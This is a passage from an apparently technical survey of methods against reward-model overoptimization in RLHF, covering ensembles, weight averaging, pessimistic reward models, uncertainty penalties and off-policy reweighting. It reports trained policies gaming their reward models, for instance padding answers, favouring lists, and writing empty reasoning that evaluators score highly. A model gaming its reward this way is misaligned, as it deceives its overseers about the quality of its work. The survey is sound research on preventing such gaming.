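Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles with three members. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of separate models and ensembles of adapters worked best. In reinforcement learning, adapters did better than heads alone. Averaging the members' scores worked about as well as a more cautious rule that subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. This may be because the optimization was fairly mild, at least in best-of-n, where they stopped at 200 draws.

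In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues compared two such rules by training a policy to summarize Reddit posts against an ensemble of five adapters. When the reward was the mean, the gold score rose and then fell substantially. When they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, the fall disappeared in runs with four different seeds. The penalty lowered the final learned reward but raised the final gold score.

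Ordinary adapters were too similar to one another to make a useful ensemble. Their disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, but after that it differed little between good responses and those of an overoptimized policy. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards the adapters for changing the trunk in different directions, and disagreement then rose more steadily as the policy moved away. Training the adapters and heads for a 7-billion-parameter model involved only 1.25% of its parameters. The researchers warn that penalizing disagreement can be too cautious about good responses just outside the training data.

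Sharing the whole trunk reduces computation further. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) put three heads on one trunk and used the minimum score as the reward. The policy reached about the same gold score as with three separate reward models, and the shared model needed one pass over the comparisons instead of three.

Another approach is to merge the reward models before training the policy. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. A policy trained on the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained on one ordinary reward model, as judged by a larger language model. Merging more networks delayed the collapse in true reward but didn't prevent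 it. Merging ten delayed it longer than merging six, but true reward peaked no higher, possibly because the extra four were less accurate.

With two networks, averaging the weights worked better than averaging the scores. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A quirk that appears in one run out of five therefore keeps 20% of its influence when the scores are averaged and 4% when the weights are.

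But a feature that every run learns keeps its full influence either way. Ramé and colleagues hope that such features are the ones that determine quality, though a preference for long answers could be just as consistent from run to run. Merging also leaves only one score for each response, so developers can no longer measure disagreement between runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) has a similar aim and merges several expert subnetworks into one reward model, since routing each response to the right experts generally makes scoring take more compute.

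### Members with different pretraining

All these savings depend on the members having a lot in common, which Gleave and Irving had already suspected was a problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained language model and checked whether the members disagreed most where they were most wrong. They measured error against labels sampled from a reward model trained on the full dataset. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the errors perfectly. Gleave and Irving thought the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several smaller models instead.

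Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and which part of a large collection of web text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, to compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. For summaries of Reddit posts and for a chatbot's replies, they used human comparisons as the fine-tuning data.

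Using different pretraining seeds for the reward models in an ensemble helped moderately. When best-of-n used 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries it chose beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90% with one that had different pretraining seeds. These ensembles took the mean of their members' scores, which usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them.

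The advantage was clearer in reinforcement learning. With a single reward model, the score from a larger evaluator often fell as the policy optimized harder, and it also fell in many cases with ensembles that used different fine-tuning seeds. With different pretraining seeds, it fell only when the ensemble consisted of the smallest reward models. However, the evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their mistakes. Comparing responses with a separate language model, PaLM 2, revealed more overoptimization.

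They then looked at how the policies had changed and found habits that no ensemble prevented:

- The chatbot put about half its replies in the form of a list, compared with about 8% of replies in the human comparisons.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

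Policies trained on individual reward models in the ensemble generally learned the same habits, so averaging the models' scores could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Why the two 2023 studies disagree

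Coste and colleagues concluded that their conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues drew a more negative conclusion. The two papers' results are compatible if most errors in the gold-model experiments differed from network to network.

Randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular kind of response. Coste's five networks were all trained on the same flipped labels, yet they disagreed much more than networks trained on clean labels, so they must have learned different things from the noise, which an ensemble can detect. But if human judges consistently favor slightly longer summaries, every network can learn that same preference and apply it to summaries twice as long.

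The reward models' higher scores for lists are harder to explain as a bias in the labels. Lists were about equally common in the replies that judges preferred and those they rejected, so the models must have learned to favor them less directly. They may have learned to reward something that lists tend to have, or the pretrained networks may have made them likely to generalize in favor of lists.

The gold model also hides some failures. It is a neural network too, so it can overrate a response for the same reason as the proxies, and the experiment then counts that response as a success. The extra overoptimization detected with PaLM 2 suggests that this happens. Zhai and colleagues also used gold-model labels when their penalty eliminated the fall, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty would do the same with human labels.

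Model size and training time may also matter. Coste's main proxies were very small, and small networks probably vary more from seed to seed. In Eisenstein's experiments with Reddit summaries, the cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean only for the smaller reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues stopped most runs after 3,000 steps. The optimistic result is convincing so far for errors that differ between networks, but the evidence gives little reason to extend it to errors that human labels or pretraining cause in all of them.

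### Five votes may count as two

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof of why averaging reward models helps. It bounds the difference in expected reward between policies trained on two reward functions by the distance between those functions on the base model's responses. It then derives how quickly an average of reward models approaches its limit as the ensemble grows. But that limit is the average result of the training procedure, which equals the true reward only if the models have no error in common.

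Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a common error costs. Suppose each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k]

This equals σ² divided by an effective number of models:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7 models with uncorrelated errors, and adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2.

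Afrin and Shihab estimated that four learned judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average error correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by all four.

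They also used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge did on average. It also overstated the quality of the selected answers less than a single judge did. No other rule, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, was clearly better than averaging at selecting correct answers. But the test could easily have missed a modest difference, because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

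Using different pretrained models should lower the correlation, and there is direct evidence that the choice of pretrained model affects the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models tended to favor words about relationships, while Llama-based models put more weight on words about individual achievement and freedom. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Five reward models built on Llama might therefore agree about freedom because they share a pretrained model, regardless of what the judges preferred.

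Even using several model families may not be enough. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. Four language models from different families were asked whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "yes". One of the four was the model being trained, and the other three were frozen.

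With several evaluators, as with one, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. With a single evaluator, typical solutions repeated the final answer many times or included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The lack of a cautious rule can't fully explain this failure, because averaging logarithms already gives a dissenting evaluator a lot of influence. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is lower than if all four had given it a probability of one in three. A high reward therefore required solutions that hardly any evaluator firmly rejected, and the policy found them. These evaluators were general language models answering a question, not reward models trained on comparisons,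 but that didn't make their agreement more reliable.

### Agreement where no member has data

When five networks give similar scores to a kind of response that was not in their training data, they may all have generalized correctly from features that still indicate quality, or they may all have the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every network's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Five scores of 1.0 for response C fit a true reward of 1 with no error exactly as well as a true reward of 0 with an error of 1 in every network.

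Agreement among the networks is therefore stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. Suppose each of five networks has a 10% chance of overrating a given bad response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate about one bad response in 100,000. But if even a tenth of each network's errors come from something they all share, such as pretraining, all five overrate at least one in 100. An optimizer that tried a thousand bad responses would probably find no unanimous mistakes if the errors were independent, but about ten if a tenth of them were shared.

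Only information from outside the ensemble can establish which responses are good. In a separate experiment with a single evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through long training when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

An ensemble can also fail to guide an agent trained from scratch. Averaging five networks worked in McKinney's two-room world partly because the comparisons covered the inside room well, so the new agents had a better place to go. If the data lacks both a beginner's clumsy behavior and the steps leading out of it, the networks may disagree about all of them. A variance penalty would then lower all those scores without showing which attempt was closest to success.

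## Uncertainty penalties and pessimistic reward models

Subtracting a penalty when an ensemble disagrees is one form of what theorists call pessimism. A pessimistic method acts on a low estimate of the reward when the data leave it uncertain. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 produce that low estimate with a single reward model.

### Why a lower bound helps

Suppose a company has to choose one of eleven stock replies to a common complaint. Customers have rated one reply 400 times, and 70% of all customers would approve of it. The other ten have four ratings each, and 40% of customers would approve of each. The company sees the ratings but not the true approval rates.

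Suppose an agent chooses between one well-tested reply, which averages about 70% approval, and ten bad replies that have four ratings each and a true approval rate of 40%. If it picks the reply with the highest average rating, it will usually pick a bad one. Each of the ten has an 18% chance of getting at least three approvals out of four, so there is an 86% chance that at least one of them does. That reply's average is then 75% or 100%, which nearly always beats the well-tested reply's average.

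The company could instead compare lower bounds on the approval rates. A standard lower bound subtracts a margin of √(log(1/δ) / 2n) from the average, where n is the number of ratings and δ is the highest acceptable chance that the true rate lies below the bound. With δ = 1%, the margin is about 8 percentage points for 400 ratings and 76 points for four. The well-tested reply gets a lower bound of about 62%, while a reply with only four ratings gets at most 24%, even if all four are approvals.

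Jiang and Xie explain why this works in general. Write R(a) for the true reward of option a, L(a) for its lower bound, and â for the option with the highest lower bound. If the bounds are all correct, then for any other option a

R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − L(â) ≤ R(a) − L(a)

The first step holds because L(â) is no higher than R(â), and the second because no option has a higher lower bound than â. So the loss is at most the amount by which the bound underrates a. Overrating caused the whole loss to response C, but it no longer adds to the loss. However, lower bounds underrate good options by more than ordinary estimates do. If one of the ten rarely rated replies would please 95% of customers, its lower bound would still be no higher than 24%, and the company would never choose it.

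### Competing with any policy the data cover

The same argument works for policies. In Jiang and Xie's version for agents that act over time, the learner keeps every candidate value function (a prediction of future reward) that is reasonably consistent with the data. It rates each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest rating. For any comparison policy π, they prove that

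J(π) − J(chosen policy) ≤ constant × √(C(π) × complexity / N)

Here J is the true average reward, N is the number of data points, and the complexity term is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and policies. C(π) measures how poorly the data cover π. In the simplest version, it is the largest density ratio between π and the data.

An ordinary method, which uses its best estimates as they are, has a similar guarantee, but with C(π) replaced by the largest value of C for any policy. That value can be very large whatever data the developer collects. If an agent makes ten two-way choices and every sequence of choices leads to a different place, the largest value is at least 1,024.

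Theorists call the weaker requirement single-policy coverage, because the data have to cover only the policy used for comparison, which doesn't have to be the best one. The result should be about as good as the best policy the data cover, so if they cover only mediocre policies, only a mediocre result is guaranteed. A better policy might still be found outside the data, but the guarantee is no reason to expect one. The proof also assumes that the candidate functions include the true one.

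Nobody can list every large neural network reward model that fits a set of comparisons, so practical methods need a way to get a low estimate of the reward with less computation.

### Training the reward model against best-of-n

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for the low estimate directly. Their method, PET (for pessimistic reward fine-tuning), trains a reward model r against a policy π that tries to score well on it:

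minimize over r, maximize over π: [V(π) − V(reference policy)] + β × loss(r)

V is the average score that r gives to a policy's responses, and loss(r) is the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. Training the policy raises its score, while training the reward model lowers that score as far as the comparisons allow. The weight β, which is 10 in the experiments, sets how heavily training penalizes a poor fit to the comparisons. Without the reference policy's score, training the reward model could reduce the first term without limit by lowering every score equally, which leaves the loss unchanged.

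Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by allowing only best-of-n policies. The best-of-n policy that scores highest on a reward model r is the one that uses r to choose among the samples, so there is no policy to train. They start from an ordinary reward model, and in each round they sample 64 responses per prompt from the base policy and pick the one with the highest score. They then adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while continuing to fit a batch of human comparisons.

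In the three-response example, response C would appear in about 6% of sets of 64 draws. If C appeared in none of the comparisons, lowering its score would not increase the loss on them, and PET would keep lowering it until best-of-n stopped choosing C. Best-of-n would then choose B, and PET would lower that score too. But B appears in many comparisons, so the increase in loss would soon outweigh the benefit of lowering its score further.

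Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared each generated summary with one written by a person. The table gives the share of comparisons that the generated summary won, which was 25.6% for the base policy alone.

| Draws (n) | Ordinary reward model | PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
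| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET did better at every n, but the ordinary reward model's win rate hadn't started to fall even at 128 draws. So at least some of PET's advantage must come from choosing better among ordinary responses rather than from preventing a collapse at high n.

The collapse did appear under reinforcement learning. The next table gives win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

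| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary, and that the penalty is too pessimistic because it rules out good policies far from the data. The bottom row supports both claims. Yet the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came within 0.6 percentage points of PET's best result, so on this task PET improved little on a simpler safeguard. PET's advantage was larger on a second task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. The language model that labeled the comparisons also did the scoring, so these scores measure the true reward.

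It is also somewhat unclear why PET succeeded without a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues' guarantee covers only best-of-n policies, and best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats from the policy that supplies its candidates. The policy trained by reinforcement learning ended up 114 nats from the reference policy, a less random version of the same model. PET had never been trained against anything so distant. Lowering the scores of overrated responses near the base policy apparently also lowered those of overrated responses much further away. That is encouraging, but one run on one dataset is weak evidence that it will happen elsewhere.

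PET also can't correct an overrated response that the base policy never gives. If response C had zero probability, it would never appear among the 64 draws, and its score would stay at 1.0 unless the other updates happened to lower it.

### Turning a novelty signal into a penalty

Another approach is to measure how unfamiliar each response is and subtract a penalty for it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, borrow a technique that researchers use to make agents explore. It trains one network, the predictor, to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on familiar inputs. The predictor does well on inputs like those it trained on and badly on others, so its error is a measure of novelty. An exploring agent earns a bonus for a large error. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign:

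penalized score = reward model's score − λ × (predictor's squared error)

Their fixed network is the first layers of the reward model. They trained a smaller predictor to reproduce those layers' output on a language model's own answers to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. This training needs no human labels. They then used the penalized score for best-of-n with up to 512 draws, on new GSM8K problems and on two benchmarks the predictor had not trained on: MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has reasoning tasks from other areas. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

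| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and helped on the other two benchmarks, even though the problems in those two were unlike anything in the predictor's training data. But on those two, the best rule was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most familiar-looking answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model relying on misleading features when problems are much harder than those it learned from. Even on GSM8K, adding the score to the penalty raised final accuracy by less than a percentage point.

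So the penalty replaced the reward model more than it repaired it. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty favored a short, correct answer in the required format, while the reward model favored a long, wrong one that wasn't. Preferring typical answers will work less well on problems the language model usually gets wrong, because the correct solution may be the unusual one.

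The predictor also measures distance from a slightly different distribution than the theory calls for, because it was trained on the language model's answers to GSM8K problems rather than on the reward model's training data. Yu and colleagues treat these answers as a convenient substitute and suggest that reusing the reward model's own prompts would be ideal. An answer could be typical for the language model but unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and it would then receive only a small penalty despite its unreliable score.

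### Predicting an interval instead of a score

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty by predicting a range. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a network on numerical ratings rather than comparisons. For each response, the network predicts a series of quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 20% or 90% of ratings should fall below. It learns a quantile at level τ by minimizing the pinball loss:

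loss = τ × (rating − prediction) if the rating is higher

loss = (1 − τ) × (prediction − rating) if the rating is lower

At τ = 0.9, predicting one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and predicting one point too high adds 0.1. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction. The reward is the predicted median.

These predicted ranges may be too narrow, so Pan and colleagues correct them with conformal prediction. They set aside a fifth of the training data for calibration. The predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into bands. For each calibration response, the researchers count how many adjacent bands it takes to include the actual rating, always using the narrowest available block of bands. They then choose a number of bands large enough for 90% of the calibration responses and use that number for every new response. A wide range means the reward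 model's prediction is uncertain.

The 90% guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. With 999 calibration responses, the chosen number is the 900th smallest count. If a new response comes from the same distribution, its count is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so there is at least a 90% chance that its interval contains the true rating. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network will need very wide intervals. The guarantee holds on average over all responses. Guaranteeing the same coverage for each kind of response requires stronger assumptions, including that the predicted quantiles become accurate.

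Pan and colleagues designed the intervals for GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In their illustration, a group of four includes a good answer with a score of 8 and a padded, repetitive answer that the reward model overrates at 20. The average is 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.66 and the good one gets −0.15.

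To reduce the harm, they convert each interval's width into a noise variance and subtract the group's average noise from the variance of its scores. What remains is their estimate of the real variation in quality, or signal. The new advantage is

[signal / (signal + noise of this response)] × (score − group average) / √signal

The fraction is close to 1 for a response with a narrow interval and close to 0 for one with a wide one. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each, the padded answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to about 0.40. The good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the overrated score is still included in the average. The method makes training respond less to uncertain scores, but unlike a true lower bound, it never turns an uncertain high score into a low one.

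The published results cover the intervals, not policies trained with them. On three datasets of rated responses, Pan and colleagues selected the half of the test set with the narrowest intervals and measured how well the reward model predicted the ratings. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the reward model explained 54% of the variance, compared with 36% for an ordinary model on a random half and 40% for an ensemble on the half where its members agreed most. The intervals are therefore informative on familiar data, but Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

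### Unsupported tokens and grid-world traps

Penalties based on distance also lower the scores of some responses that the reward model judges accurately. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by training the reward model to predict both the reward and the next token in its training data. They assign the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens, which the data would practically never contain at that point in the text. Supported tokens keep their usual values as long as the policy uses no unsupported ones, and in theory training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

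The reward model does seem to be less accurate beyond this boundary. It agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones. In reinforcement learning with three sizes of reward model, the gold score kept rising under this method, while most alternatives overoptimized, including two ensembles of four. But a response can be unfamiliar even if every token in it is supported, such as a summary made of ordinary sentences that is twice the usual length.

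Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty. The uncertainty combines disagreement among five value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. In a 10-by-10 grid, an agent could earn 10 points by reaching a goal or repeatedly collect 4 points from three trap squares. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times, while the agent using the uncertainty discount visited them 274 times, or 94% fewer.

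This shows that a discount works when the uncertainty estimate is good, and the experiment practically guaranteed a good estimate. Singha programmed one annotator to rate the traps erratically and another to find them moderately appealing, so the annotators disagreed most about the traps. The cautious agent also seems to have rarely reached the goal, since its average reward was 1.2 per episode and walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8. In a simulated walking task, Walker2d, ordinary agents' returns jumped to about 350, while the cautious agent's stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to move smoothly. Singha attributes the higher returns to exploits of the simulator, but they could also have come from better walking.

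### Is the estimate right where it matters?

All these methods need the uncertainty estimate to be large wherever the reward model badly overrates something. Singha formally assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. If an overrated response has the same measured uncertainty as a good one, both receive the same penalty, so a penalty large enough to reject the first would reject the second too.

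There is good reason to doubt that uncertainty estimates are reliable far from the data, because they are usually learned from the same sample as the reward or a similar one. A quantile network is trained on how much ratings vary among familiar responses. On an unfamiliar response, its predicted range is an extrapolation, just like its predicted score, and the pinball loss does not force that range to be wide. The novelty predictor has a related weakness. When Yu and colleagues gave it an architecture that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately, best-of-n accuracy fell, so choosing the predictor by its training loss would have produced a worse detector. They infer that the more accurate predictor also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer identified them.

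Conformal calibration doesn't solve the problem, because its guarantee applies to new responses that resemble the calibration set, and optimization breaks that condition almost immediately. Suppose the intervals miss 10% of true ratings, and half of those ratings fall below the interval, meaning the reward model badly overrated the response. Then 64 draws from the base policy have a 96% chance of including at least one such response. Best-of-n picks the highest score, so it is more likely than a random draw to pick an overrated response. The 90% guarantee no longer applies to the selected response, even though every candidate came from the same distribution as the calibration set. Reinforcement learning then adds responses that the calibration set never contained. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the intervals unreliable, and propose recalibrating them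 during training. That would require new ratings of the current policy's responses, which a developer could also use to correct the reward model.

PET depends less on a separate measure of uncertainty because it searches for overrated responses and lowers their scores. However, it assumes that the responses it searches resemble those the final policy will find.

The evidence for uncertainty estimates is better close to the training data. Dai and colleagues' boundary separated reliable scores from unreliable ones on responses that policies produced during training. Yu and colleagues' predictor worked on two benchmarks it had never seen. It also did much better when trained to reproduce the reward model's features than when trained to reproduce a random network's features. The random-network version never got above 75% on GSM8K at n = 512. So uncertainty estimates can be useful at the moderate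 distances from the training data that language models usually reach, even without a guarantee.

### The cost of caution

A novelty penalty strong enough to stop every exploit would also stop most improvements, because both involve behavior that is rare in the data. For example, it would have discouraged the trick that Brown's agent discovered in Q\*bert.

Xu and colleagues reply that the loss on the comparisons keeps PET from becoming too pessimistic, since PET can't lower a score that the data support. This protects good behavior only if it resembles the data. Yu and colleagues say their penalty is more selective than rules that keep the whole distribution of responses close to the base policy, and on GSM8K it worked well over a range of strengths. They accept that the best strength depends on the task and on how reliable the reward model is. A developer would need some true rewards to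 find that strength. Dai and colleagues reply that their method sacrifices only behavior that the data don't support.

Singha acknowledges that too strong a penalty can hinder early exploration and suggests adjusting it during training. The proposed discount is meant to be gentle, because dividing a positive value shrinks it without making it negative. But dividing a negative value moves it closer to zero, which makes the action look better. An action worth −1 with no uncertainty keeps its value, while an equally bad action with high uncertainty might be discounted to −0.33. In a grid where every step carries a small negative reward, many early values are negative, so the rule may at first encourage the agent to take uncertain actions.

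### When every early state is unfamiliar

Jiang and Xie contrast pessimism with the optimism that usually drives exploration. An optimistic agent visits uncertain states to learn about them, while a pessimistic one stays close to the data. Pessimism suits a language model that begins as the base policy, but an agent trained from random weights must first pass through states that a penalty marks as unreliable to reach the data.

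If the penalty is about the same in all those states, it changes little. Subtracting 0.5 from every step doesn't change the ranking of equally long attempts, so the agent still follows whatever arbitrary scores the reward model gives to clumsy behavior. If episodes vary in length, the penalty can also do harm, since a simulated robot that loses 0.5 per step may do best by falling over at once if a fall ends the episode. Dai and colleagues' rule has a similar problem because it gives the same minimum value to every action when an agent has only unsupported actions available. The researchers note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no response that the reward model can judge reliably, and leave this case to further study.

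Under Pan and colleagues' rule, the signal and all the advantages are close to zero if the estimated noise is larger than the variation in scores. That is a reasonable response to worthless scores, but the agent would learn almost nothing.

A novelty penalty could help if it shrank steadily as the agent's behavior came to resemble the data. The penalty would then guide the agent toward the data, and if the data came from a competent agent, the new agent would be learning partly by imitation. But the predictor's training doesn't ensure that its error falls steadily in this way. The error might be equally large for a robot that flails and one that has almost learned to run.

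PET would need a different source of responses, because the base policy doesn't make the mistakes a new agent makes. A developer could sample responses from the new agent and lower the scores of those the reward model scored highest. This might remove the false peaks in the reward where a new agent gets stuck, and it resembles how Sapora and colleagues added fresh learners to their training.

Singha's agents started from scratch, but the simulated annotators could rate every action in every state, so labels were available for the whole environment. The experiments on PET, the novelty penalty and unsupported tokens all used language models that could already write.

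The theory doesn't cover this difficulty either, because single-policy coverage assumes that the learner can find the policy with the best worst-case value. In McKinney's two-room world, the relearner didn't have to search for its policy, so a reliable penalty on the outside room would probably have been enough to keep it inside. The relearners in HalfCheetah did have to search, so even if a perfect penalty had made good running the highest-scoring behavior, they would still have needed a reward that distinguished one kind of flailing from another.

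## Adapting the reward model during training without new human labels

An uncertainty penalty lowers scores that may be wrong but doesn't make them more accurate. Retraining the reward model as the policy changes might, but collecting new human judgments of the current policy's behavior is expensive, so several groups have tried to retrain without them. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons, while other methods use signals from the current policy.

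### Why the best fit changes with the policy

Ackermann's method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, addresses the errors a reward model makes because its network is too simple to match the human reward everywhere. After training, these errors tend to remain where the training data has few comparisons.

Suppose a language model can give a short, medium or long answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only add a fixed amount b to the score for each step up in length, so it can't represent a peak in the middle. The base policy gives short answers 60% of the time, medium answers 30% and long answers 10%. Two-thirds of the comparisons between answers of different lengths then compare a short answer with a medium one, and the medium one usually wins. The best fit is b = 0.31, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

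Reinforcement learning therefore makes the answers longer. Suppose the policy now gives short answers 10% of the time, medium answers 60% and long answers 30%. Among pairs of its answers that differ in length, two-thirds would compare a medium answer with a long one, and the shorter answer would usually win. The best fit is now b = −0.31.

A larger network could fit all three rewards at once, so the method helps most when the reward model is small for its task.

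### Counting old comparisons by their new probability

Ackermann and colleagues multiply the usual loss for each old comparison by a weight w:

loss = average of w × [−log P(winner preferred to loser)]

w = [P_new(winner) / P_base(winner)] × [P_new(loser) / P_base(loser)]

Each factor is a density ratio. The judge's probability of choosing the winner cancels because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers. In the example, the ratios are 1/6 for short answers, 2 for medium ones and 3 for long ones.

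| Pair | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 36% | 0.33 | 12% |
| Medium and long | 6% | 6 | 36% |
| Short and long | 12% | 0.5 | 6% |
| Same length | 46% | 0.03 to 9 | 46% |

The last column is the mix of pairs the current policy would produce, so training on the weighted comparisons gives b = −0.31 without new labels.

The new slope is useful only near the current policy. If the policy kept following it, the policy would end up giving only short answers, which are as bad as long ones. In theory, the reward model therefore needs retraining after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy on 100,000 responses, compute new weights, retrain the reward model and repeat. They also measure the KL penalty from the policy at the most recent retraining rather than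 from the base policy, because the new reward model should be accurate near that more recent policy.

Retraining the reward model more often gave worse final results. The researchers suspect the cause is the value network, a separate network that predicts reward and helps train the policy. They reset it whenever the reward model changes, and it predicts poorly until it has trained for a while.

### A few comparisons can dominate

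Weighting reduces the effective number of comparisons, even in the small example. A standard estimate of this effective number is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Here that equals the actual number of comparisons divided by the square of the average density ratio. The average ratio is 2.12, so 1,000 old comparisons are equivalent to about 220 equally weighted ones. With an average ratio of 30, they would be equivalent to about one.

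Ratios for real text are much larger because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for a related fine-tuning method. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the base policy to write each of 100 tokens, the response's ratio is about 14,000. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 190 million, so a single comparison could outweigh all the others.

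Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best fit for the current policy as the number of comparisons grows. But their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest possible weight. In the example, the largest weight is 9, for a pair of long answers, and offsetting it would take roughly 81 times as many comparisons.

To keep the weights under control, they flatten them. Their main language-model experiments use

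w = [P_new / (0.9 × P_base + 0.1 × P_new)]^0.001

where P_new and P_base are now the probabilities of the whole pair. The fraction in brackets can't exceed 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.002. So no comparison counts for more than 1.002 times its usual amount, and one that has become 10^22 times less likely still counts for about 95%. The researchers describe the power of 0.001 as roughly taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but for a pair of 106-token responses that would be a power of about 0.005. Their weights are flatter still, and close to equal.

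### Summarization and chat results

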